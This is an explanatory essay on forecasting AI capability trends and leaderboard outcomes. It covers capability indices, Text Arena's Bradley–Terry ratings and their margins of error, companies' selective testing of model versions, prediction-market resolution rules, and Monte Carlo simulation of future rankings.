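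Each forecast has a drawback. The low-elicitation forecast uses comparable scores, but they are lower than anyone competing for the record would accept. The high-elicitation forecast tracks the public record, which threshold questions are usually about, but its data points come from different harnesses. If harnesses improved along with the models, the fitted curve counts both gains as model progress, and it will overshoot if the harnesses stop improving.

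On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%, probably because fewer people had tried to raise that score. RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, had public results for only eight frontier models and none with high elicitation. The projected date for matching its human experts was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

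### Putting models and tests on one scale

The principal component needs a fairly full table of scores, but real tables are mostly empty. Nobody runs a 2019 reading test on a 2026 model, and the models of 2019 would score zero on FrontierMath. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, which lets them work with the gaps. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

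$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the model's *capability score*, a single number estimated from many benchmarks together. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Fitting $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ minimizes the squared errors plus a mild penalty on extreme values.

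Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. Model A scores 73% on it, so its capability is 1, because $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. Model A also scores 27% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model B scores 73% on the harder benchmark, so its capability is 3. B does not need to take the easy benchmark, where it would score about 95% and be hard to distinguish from a much stronger model. A third benchmark can extend the scale beyond B in the same way.

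The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a set of sentence puzzles called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The fit doesn't use release dates, yet frontier capability rises in a fairly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Dropping random sets of benchmarks hardly changed that rate.

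Converting a capability score back to a benchmark score is least reliable for the newest and hardest tests. A frontier score of 2% means $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$ is about −3.9. The test could have a slope of 1 and a difficulty 3.9 units above the model's capability, or a slope of 4 and a difficulty less than 1 unit above it. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach 50% in about seven years in the first case and in 21 months in the second. Nobody can tell which is right until models score higher. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests, which would make the predicted progress on them too slow.

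### The Rosetta Stone forecasts

Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest. They fitted the trend to the frontier models known at the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had chosen the date as a hard case because the first reasoning models were about to appear, and reasoning models set every later record in their data. Such a small error in a hard case is encouraging, but we can't tell from one starting date how large the errors usually are.

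They projected a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028, three years after they wrote. This is roughly three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. As in the METR projections, the result depends on which period is used to estimate the rate. When they allowed the slope to change once, the best fit placed the change in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. At the faster rate, capability would rise from GPT-5's 2.65 to about 4.7 in three years. The evidence for the change is weak by itself, because the same procedure wrongly found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Epoch AI's later comparison of curve shapes is stronger evidence.

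Capability units mean little to most readers, so Ho and colleagues also converted them into METR's time horizons. Their formula, $\exp(3.69\,C_m-4.58)$ minutes, fits METR's models well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (an $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit). Their 2028 projection converts to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The 17 weeks appear to be weeks of 168 hours. A capability of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours in the formula, which is 11 such weeks, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The difference between 11 and 17 weeks is what one would expect from rounding the capability, since an extra 0.1 units lengthens the horizon by almost half. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, so converting the projected capability into a horizon this long is a second extrapolation.

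### A check on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same model to new scores and publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart in the Rosetta Stone results, so one unit equals about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. Its later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

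GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 392 days later. At 15 points a year, the projection for that day is

$$150+15\times\frac{392}{365}\approx 166.$$

Epoch AI reported 167. The line also came close for the other models that set records in 2026:

| Record-setting model | Release date | Projected | Epoch AI's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 157.5 | 156.2 |
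| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 160.6 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.6 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 166.1 | 167 |

This is a good result for a straight line, but the table makes it look better than it is because it compares the line with the record only on days when someone had just set a record. The record rises in steps, while the line rises every day. At the end of August, the line was at 166 and the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. A forecaster who had bet on 165 by 31 August would have lost, although the trend was right a few days later.

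The index values are also less precise than their decimal places imply. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five months of progress at the projected rate. Forecast misses of a point or less are therefore too small to measure reliably.

A forecast of the index must still be converted into a forecast of a benchmark score. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve that gives the expected score at any index value. The same index value can correspond to very different scores on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an index value of 142 and scores 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition but 19% on FrontierMath.

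### Whether one number is enough

The two-step method assumes that models with equal general ability get about equal scores on the target benchmark. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared coding and science scores for 34 models from ten companies and found problems with this assumption. The five best coding models differed by only 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Coding scores no longer separated the leading models, so any overall ranking of them depended on which other tests were included.

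The second problem is specialisation. Amin fitted a line that predicts a model's science score from its coding score. Google's models scored on average 5.5 points higher in science than the line predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower, so Google's models were relatively stronger in science and Anthropic's in coding. Amin also left out one company at a time and predicted its science scores from the other companies' models. These predictions were off by 9.2 points on average, and by 12.4 points for Anthropic.

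These figures call for some caution because most of the scores were reported by the companies themselves, and at least one row looks wrong. Amin lists Llama 4 Maverick at 84.8% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Epoch AI's index puts Maverick more than ten points below every version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in separate data. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who named the second principal component "Claudiness", meaning strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

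The rankings of the leading models of late 2026, and the gaps between them, also vary from test to test. In Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra leads on five of nine measures and Fable on four. In the scores published in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Gemini 4 Carbon beats Astra by 12.5 points on a test of business workflows and trails it by 4.3 on a coding test. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its newer GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a professional-work benchmark and passes legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate.

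One argument for a single capability score is that benchmark scores are closely correlated. In Amin's own data, the correlation between coding and science scores is 0.72. For nine models that also had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, one component accounts for 82% of the variation across the three tests, close to the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues' capability score also correlates with METR's time horizons more strongly than most single benchmarks do, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

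Both sides can be right because they are comparing models released over different lengths of time. The models in Amin's analysis came out over nearly two years, and almost everything improved in that time. Scores on two tests will correlate strongly over such a period even if the tests measure rather different skills. Among models released in the same month, general progress explains less of the difference in scores and specialisation explains more. A single capability score can therefore be good enough to forecast when scores will pass 80% but a poor guide to which company will get there first.

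Specialisation affects threshold forecasts too. The logistic curve gives the score of a typical model at a given level of ability, but a threshold question depends on the best score of any model. When several companies are close to the frontier, the record on a coding test will often belong to a model that is unusually good at coding for its general ability. A forecast for the typical frontier model will therefore tend to underestimate the record. The forecaster can correct for this by checking how far above the curve past record holders on that benchmark scored.

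For a rank forecast, correcting for a company's usual advantage on a particular test matters more than the trend. In late 2025, the ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' analysis were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress. A company's advantage on a test can easily outweigh a gap that small. Preference votes are less closely related to the benchmarks in the index than other tests are, as Claude Fable 5.2's seventh place in the Text Arena showed.

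## What decides first place on a leaderboard

First place on the Text Arena goes to the model with the highest rating, which is estimated from votes. A model can lead because people prefer it, because of chance variation in the votes, or because its company tested many versions and kept the one that scored best. Two forecasting questions about the "best AI model" can also have different winners on the same day if they are worded differently.

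### How votes become ratings

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair to any model that had mostly met strong opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model $i$ a rating $R_i$ and predicts each vote from the gap between two ratings:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

This is another logistic curve. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning, a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a 200-point lead gives it 76%. The fitted ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code for this calculation, also produces a 95% confidence interval for each rating.

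Arena once used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) explains that Elo has a setting for how far one win or loss moves the ratings, so the rankings depend partly on how the operator sets it. Bradley–Terry has no such setting, and it fits all the votes together, so their order doesn't affect the ratings.

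Ratings are relative because the formula uses only the gap between them. That gap can also depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the fit gives all three the same rating. Without C, A would lead B by 70 points. Real preferences are rarely this circular, but a single number per model can't capture them perfectly, so new opponents can shift the gap between two models that haven't changed.

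Votes also reflect things other than the quality of the answer. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles started inside ordinary chats and found two biases in them. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_i-R_j)+\gamma x.$$

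For the first bias, $x$ records which model is on the left, and $\gamma$ is the estimated advantage of being there. The rating then excludes this advantage. *Style control*, an option that is on by default in the Text Arena, makes the same correction for features such as an answer's length and formatting.

### The table for 5–11 October 2026

The top of the Text Arena table that IT之家 (2026) published for that week looked like this:

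| Place | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,525 ± 9 | 4,892 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 8 | 6,272 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,504 ± 3 | 79,415 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 40,026 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 65,192 |

Argon's lead over Opus 5.5 is 18 points. Putting that gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-18/400}}\approx 0.526,$$

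so people prefer Argon's answer about 53% of the time. Most users would not notice such a small difference.

The chance that Opus 5.5 is really the better-liked model is a separate question. The numbers after the ± signs are margins of error. If they are independent 95% margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, the gap is

$$z=\frac{1.96\,(R_1-R_2)}{\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2}}=\frac{1.96\times 18}{\sqrt{9^2+8^2}}\approx 2.93$$

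standard errors wide. Before seeing the votes, a forecaster might have had no reason to favour either model. In that case, the chance that the true order is reversed is the area of the normal curve beyond 2.93, or about 0.2%.

A model that is preferred 53% of the time can have a near-certain lead because there are thousands of votes. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 52.6% of the time is hard to tell from a fair coin after 20 tosses, but about 1,400 tosses are typically enough to show that it is biased.

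The places below are much closer together. Only 10 points separate third place from tenth. The same calculation gives very different results for different pairs, including two from the table that IT之家 published for 23–29 November:

| Pair | Gap | Higher model preferred | Chance the true order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon over Opus 5.5, October | 18 | 52.6% | 0.2% |
| Opus 5.5 over Opus 4.6, October | 3 | 50.4% | 25% |
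| Gemini 4 Carbon over Argon, November | 7 | 51.0% | 11% |
| Carbon over Meta's Muse Wonder, November | 15 | 52.2% | 0.6% |

In November there was an 11% chance that Argon was really better liked than Carbon, but Google would lead either way. Meta would be the true leader only if Muse Wonder were better than all of Google's models. The chance of that is less than 0.6%, which is the chance that Muse Wonder is better than Carbon alone.

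Arena publishes a similar measure for each model, the *rank spread*, which is the range of places that the confidence intervals allow. According to Arena's *Ranking method*, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. In October, Argon's interval started at 1,516 and Opus 5.5's ended at 1,515, so no other model in the published top ten could be first. Opus 5.5 could rank anywhere from second to ninth, and possibly lower.

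These calculations assume that the errors in two ratings are independent, which is not fully true because both models face many of the same opponents. The margins also cover only the luck of which votes came in, not any bias that Arena has yet to find. A leaderboard question is about the published order, not the true one. Most of the votes behind next week's table are already counted in this week's, so a pair with a 25% chance of being in the wrong order has less than a 25% chance of swapping places within a few days.

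Models with close scores still swap places. Opus 5.5 had been fourth a week before the October table. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 were tied at 1,504 in October and had changed places by mid-November, with no new version of either. More votes narrow a score's margin of error, but halving it takes roughly four times as many. Argon's margin of error fell from 9 points to 5 as its vote count rose to 28,856. Carbon's stayed at 10 through late November because its vote count stayed at about 4,260 for three weeks.

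### The best of many tries

The calculation so far assumes that companies enter each model only once. If a company tests several versions and keeps the one with the highest rating, that rating will be too high on average.

Suppose ten versions are equally good, with a true rating of 1,500, and each measured rating has a standard error of 5 points. The highest measured rating will average about 1,508 by luck alone, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. This excess grows slowly with the number of versions, averaging 10 points with 27 versions and 11 with 50.

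New votes gradually remove the excess. If the winning version was rated 10 points too high after 3,000 votes and then collects 9,000 more, only a quarter of its votes come from the lucky period, so about 2.5 points of the excess remain. The effect therefore matters most for forecasts made just after a model appears.

Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest measured rating also finds real improvements. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is 6 points. The top-rated version will then look about 23 points better than the average version, with 17 of those points real and 6 due to luck. More votes will remove only the 6 points of luck. The other 17 may not mean that the model is better in general, because the company may just have found the version whose style voters like best.

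When a model's first votes are lucky, its rating should fall as more votes come in, and public tables occasionally show what looks like this. On Arena's web development table, Claude Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1,838 from only 1,215 votes in IT之家's mid-November figures. The rating fell to 1,824 a week later and 1,822 the week after. This is only one model, and the whole fall was within the original margin of 21 points.

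### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices gave a few companies this kind of advantage. They studied 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of them worked at the AI company Cohere, and some had entered their own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

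Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that Arena let companies test unreleased models under anonymous names and didn't require them to publish every result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies received very different amounts of data. Through their models' battles, Google received an estimated 19.2% of all test prompts and OpenAI received 20.4%. On some days, models from one of these companies appeared at up to ten times the highest rate for models from the non-profit Allen AI. Companies can train on these prompts and votes. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

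The third complaint was about removing models. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had stopped using 205 of the 243, usually without telling the provider. They argue that this can make the ratings unreliable. Bradley–Terry assumes that a model's strength stays the same over time, but voters' prompts change. A model removed in 2024 was judged on that year's prompts and opponents, and it can be compared with a 2026 model only through a chain of votes involving other models.

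#### Arena's reply

Arena's *Our response* disputed much of this. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity for, and that Arena had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025. It also rejected the ArenaHard result as evidence about its own leaderboard, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI model as the judge. This objection fairly limits the finding, since the experiment shows that the data help on similar prompts but doesn't measure how many places a company would gain among human voters.

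The sharpest disagreement was over the size of the selection effect. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, argues that the paper's simulation showed a 100-point gain from testing 20 versions only because of the spread the researchers chose for the simulated ratings. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

As a rough check, Argon's margin of error in the October table, 9 points at 4,892 votes, implies a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good versions would then score about 13 points too high by luck, close to Arena's 11. For luck to add 100 points with 20 versions, the standard error would have to be about 54 points, nine times as large, so a gain of that size would require real differences between the versions.

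Arena was also right about the test in which one model was entered twice and scored 1,069 and 1,054. With margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points, two identical models would differ by at least 15 points about 38% of the time.

The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for their share of the leaderboard and gave 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

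None of this answers the objection that Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, considered most important in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Arena had first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but Willison pointed out that a company could still test dozens of versions and release the winner while the other scores stayed hidden. He wanted the table to show how many versions each company had tried and how they had scored.

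An 11-point effect is also large compared with many leads. It is more than Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon in late November and most of Carbon's 15-point lead over Muse Wonder. Arena is probably right that luck adds only a few points and soon fades, but a few points can decide first place on a fixed day.

#### What Arena changed

In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to battles between frequently sampled models so that they no longer dominate the fit. This widened the confidence intervals. In September, it added a "preliminary" tag for models it had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has received enough new votes. A forecaster can use it as a warning that a new leader's rating may still be partly due to luck.

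In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises to publish a list of all retired models, which addresses one of the paper's complaints. Arena also requires at least one publicly available model in every battle. For models listed before their official release, the developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. This matters because Meta had used a special version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that differed from the public one.

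Arena has not adopted the two reforms that would have done most to limit selection. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once, for example at three. Arena still lets a company test several versions, without saying how many, and withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Reweighting the votes makes the ratings fairer, but it doesn't change how much data each company receives.

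Arena has since added a system, described in *AutoEval scores*, in which an AI model trained on past votes predicts how people would vote, so a new model can have a rating within an hour of its release. Human votes later replace these predictions. In Arena's tests, AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their true gap exceeded 10 points. Arena calls models within 5 points of each other statistically indistinguishable even with human votes. AutoEval is therefore a useful early sign of whether a new model will be near the top, but not of which closely rated model will rank first.

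### How the question picks a winner

The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket both ask about first place on the Text Arena on 31 December 2026. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) compares their rules:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on | a named model | a company |
| Time of check (Eastern) | 10 am | noon |
| Main criterion | best possible rank | rank |
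| First tie-break | higher score | higher score, including hidden decimals |
| Further tie-breaks | more votes, then earlier release | company name in alphabetical order |

Both markets use the table with style control removed. Polymarket also ignores models whose score comes from AutoEval.

#### Score or rank

Polymarket used to order models by score, but its December 2026 rule starts with rank. The rule for 31 October 2025, as copied in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, used the highest Arena score and broke ties alphabetically by company.

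Copies of the rule for 30 June 2026 differ. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* has the old wording, with score first. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of June* has the new wording, with rank first and then the unrounded score. Both give the same date and noon deadline. Polymarket may have rewritten the question or run two versions of it, and the copies don't show which. A trader who read only one copy could have been wrong about the rule.

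The change matters little, because a rule that starts with rank and breaks ties by score picks the same winner as a rule that uses score alone. Arena's older tables let several models share a rank if their confidence intervals overlapped. In a copy of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 both ranked first, with scores of 1,451 and 1,446. The model with the highest score always ranks first under this system, because no other model's whole interval can lie above its own, and it then wins any tie on score.

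The tie-break can change the result. A rule that used rank and then alphabetical order would have picked Anthropic over Google in the October 2025 table, despite Anthropic's lower score. Rounding can matter as well. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both showed 1,512 in late November 2026, in third and fourth place. If two such models were tied for first and Meta's was ahead by a fraction of a point that wasn't displayed, a rule that used the displayed score and then alphabetical order would pick Google, while Polymarket's current rule would pick Meta.

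Arena now gives every model its own rank, in order of score, and shows overlaps only in the rank spread. This makes exact ties at the top much less likely.

#### Style control

With style control off, a model keeps any advantage it gets from the length and layout of its answers. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows that Polymarket ran a separate question for December 2025 with style control on, so traders could bet on either ranking.

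Google's Carbon led both tables in late November 2026. Apparently with style control removed, DeFi Rate lists Carbon at 1,539 on 24 November, 11 points ahead of Argon at 1,528. IT之家 has Carbon at 1,527 in that week's default table, 7 points ahead of Argon at 1,520.

The setting probably made much more difference earlier in the year. DeFi Rate records Claude Opus 5 as the winner of Kalshi's August question, which closed at the end of that month, but Opus 5 was outside the top ten in IT之家's default table for 5–11 October. The five weeks in between may explain some of this, but only a few new models had entered near the top by then. Anyone who forecasts a market from the default table may be using the wrong ranking.

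#### Company or model

Polymarket's company contracts also cover models not yet released, while Kalshi's list of models doesn't always include the eventual winner. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models listed on Kalshi won. In July and September, Anthropic won on Polymarket and no Kalshi contract paid out.

In twelve of the fifteen months from August 2025 to October 2026, DeFi Rate's results show that the winning model on Kalshi belonged to the winning company on Polymarket. Only the difference in which models were on offer visibly changed who got paid. Differences in the hour of the check or in the tie-break rules never produced different winning companies.

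The prices of a company's listed models don't add up to the company's chance of winning, because they leave out the chance that an unlisted model from the same company comes first.

#### The hour of the check

A two-hour gap between checks matters only if the top of the table changes in between, which is rare. But Arena can add a new model at any hour, and new models often enter at the top. Gemini 4 Argon arrived on 30 September, the last day of Polymarket's September question. It was first in the tables that followed, but Anthropic won the September question.

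Arena probably added Argon after the noon check, though it is also possible that Argon did not lead the table without style control on its first day. If Arena added it after noon, a few hours decided the September question, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted the release date and rating of Google's next model would still have lost.

If Arena is unavailable at noon, Polymarket settles the market using the first reading after the table returns. A model that Arena adds during the outage could then win a market that would otherwise have closed without it.

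## Simulating a future leaderboard

A forecaster can account for models not yet released by drawing them at random from stated assumptions, repeating this thousands of times and counting how often each company ends up first. This is called a *Monte Carlo simulation*.

For a question that closes at time $T$, each run has six steps:

1. Copy the current leaderboard, with each contender's score and margin of error.
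2. For each company, draw the dates of its new releases up to $T$.
3. For each new model, draw a true score $\theta=L+d_k+u$. Here $L$ is the true score of the best model so far, $d_k$ is how far above or below it company $k$'s new models usually land, and $u$ is random variation.
4. Draw the delay before the leaderboard lists the model, and discard the model if it would appear after $T$.
5. Add measurement error to get the published score, $Y=\theta+\varepsilon$.
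6. Apply the resolution rule to the published scores at $T$ and record the winner.

If company $k$ wins $W_k$ of $N$ runs, its forecast probability is $W_k/N$. With 10,000 runs, this fraction has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, but that includes only the random variation from sampling. If the assumed release rate is wrong, more runs will not correct the resulting error.

### Data for each step

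Past releases show roughly how often each company releases a new model. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 in five steps averaging 74 days, and OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in five steps averaging 52 days.

The forecaster also has to choose which companies to simulate. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and by at least four. When forecasting only a few months ahead, the forecaster can therefore give Chinese companies a small chance of first place without modelling each one in detail.

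The quality of a new model is harder to predict. One approach is to look at how past challengers compared with the leader when they came out. The table lists ten flagship launches by American companies that were not leading Epoch AI's index at the time, with the gaps calculated from its June 2026 data:

| New model | Launch date | Leader | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | +3.0 |
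| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | −0.8 |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | −3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | −9.0 |
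| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | −3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | −0.3 |

The new models scored 1.8 points below the leader on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Two of the ten took the lead. A normal distribution with the same average and spread would put 29% of new models ahead.

Two of the failures were close. Opus 4.6 scored higher than the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day. Fable 5 was just behind GPT-5.5 Pro in June but ahead of it in Epoch AI's later estimates. Close results are expected if the leading companies are close together. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. At 15 index points a year, two months is 2.5 points, less than the standard deviation in the table.

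These gaps apply only to Epoch AI's index. OpenAI led that index for most of the period in the table, but its best model ranked 18th on the Text Arena on 19 August 2026, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate of $d_k$ for each leaderboard.

The forecaster can take measurement error from the margins that the Text Arena publishes. On a benchmark of fixed tasks, the forecaster can estimate it by resampling the tasks, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does for SWE-bench. This method gives the probability that each model would take each rank on a new set of tasks. The paper also analyses the *winner's curse*, the inflated score of a model that ranks first partly by luck. A simulation reproduces this effect if it adds the errors before it ranks the models. For models already on the Text Arena, the forecaster should keep most of the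 current error instead of drawing a new one, because most of today's votes will still count at time $T$.

On some leaderboards, two models can swap places even though neither has a new result. GIFT-Eval, which compares models that forecast time series, orders them by their average rank across many tests, so a new entry can push one model down on more tests than another. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) replayed 141 updates of this table. In 14 of them, models in the top ten swapped places although nobody had rerun either one. Over the next two months, 38 more updates produced eight more such swaps, seven of them between the same two models. A simulation of a table like this therefore has to include new entries, even those with no chance of winning.

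Listing delays have recently been short. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and it appeared in the IT之家 (ITHome) table for 16–22 November with 5,555 votes. But the table a forecaster starts from may be older than its date suggests. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) has a top ten for 12–18 October with exactly the same scores and vote counts as the week before.

The last step has to use the version of the table named in the question. Kalshi's August contract paid out on Claude Opus 5, but Claude Fable 5 led the default table on 21 August, according to Mehr News. A simulation of the default table would therefore probably have given the right company but the wrong model.

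### Published simulations

Published simulations that run all six steps for a real leaderboard are hard to find. The closest is in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which simulates six AI companies, a benchmark operator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. In each round, the operator measures every company's abilities with some noise and publishes the highest measurement so far. The published scores therefore never fall, and lucky results stay in the table.

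Dave and colleagues used a simulation to examine whether secret test questions would bring benchmark scores closer to what customers experience. The secret questions narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers call the simulation a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor", and it doesn't try to reproduce real release dates. But it includes an effect the six steps leave out: high scores attract customers and investment, which pay for better models later. A forecaster who ignores this may underestimate how often a leading company stays in front.

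*Foresight Arena* (2026) ranks AI forecasting agents by the squared error of their probabilities. After 50 simulated rounds and about 350 predictions per agent, the errors of the top three ranged from 0.1945 to 0.1960, with standard errors of about 0.01, so their order was mostly luck. The agents stayed the same throughout, so the simulation covers only the effect of chance in the measurements and not how new releases would change the table.

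### An illustrative case

With simple enough assumptions, a formula can replace the simulation. In a hypothetical example, a company leads with 80 days to go and has four rivals. Each rival releases a model every 90 days on average, at random times, and each release has a 20% chance of beating the leader.

The rivals will release $4\times 80/90\approx 3.56$ models on average, of which $0.2\times 3.56\approx 0.71$ will beat the leader. If successful releases arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance that there are none is

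$$e^{-0.71}\approx 49\%.$$

If each release has a 10% chance of success, the leader has a 70% chance of staying first. If each release has a 30% chance of success, the leader's chance falls to 34%. It is also 34% if the success rate stays at 20% but the release interval shortens to 60 days.

Two of the ten launches on Epoch AI's index succeeded, a rate of 20%, but that record is also compatible with any rate from about 3% to 56%. As the rate rises across that range, the leader's chance falls from 91% to 14%. Past launches alone are therefore a weak basis for this forecast, and the forecaster also needs information about how far ahead the leader is and what its rivals are about to release.

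The formula also leaves out several things that happen on real leaderboards. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone:

| Assumption | Chance of leading on day 80 |
|---|---|
| Original case | 49% |
| The leader also releases every 90 days on average, and its first new model halves its rivals' chances | 56% |
| A company that has lost the lead has a 20% chance of regaining it with each new model | 53% |
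| All rivals have a 10% chance or all have a 30% chance, with equal probability | 52% |
| All rivals have no chance or all have a 40% chance, with equal probability | 62% |

Regaining the lead helps only if the question asks who is first on day 80. The chance of leading without a break is still 49%. If all five companies are equally good, the chance of leading on the day is

$$\frac15+\frac45 e^{-0.89}\approx 53\%,$$

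and it falls towards one in five as the deadline moves further away.

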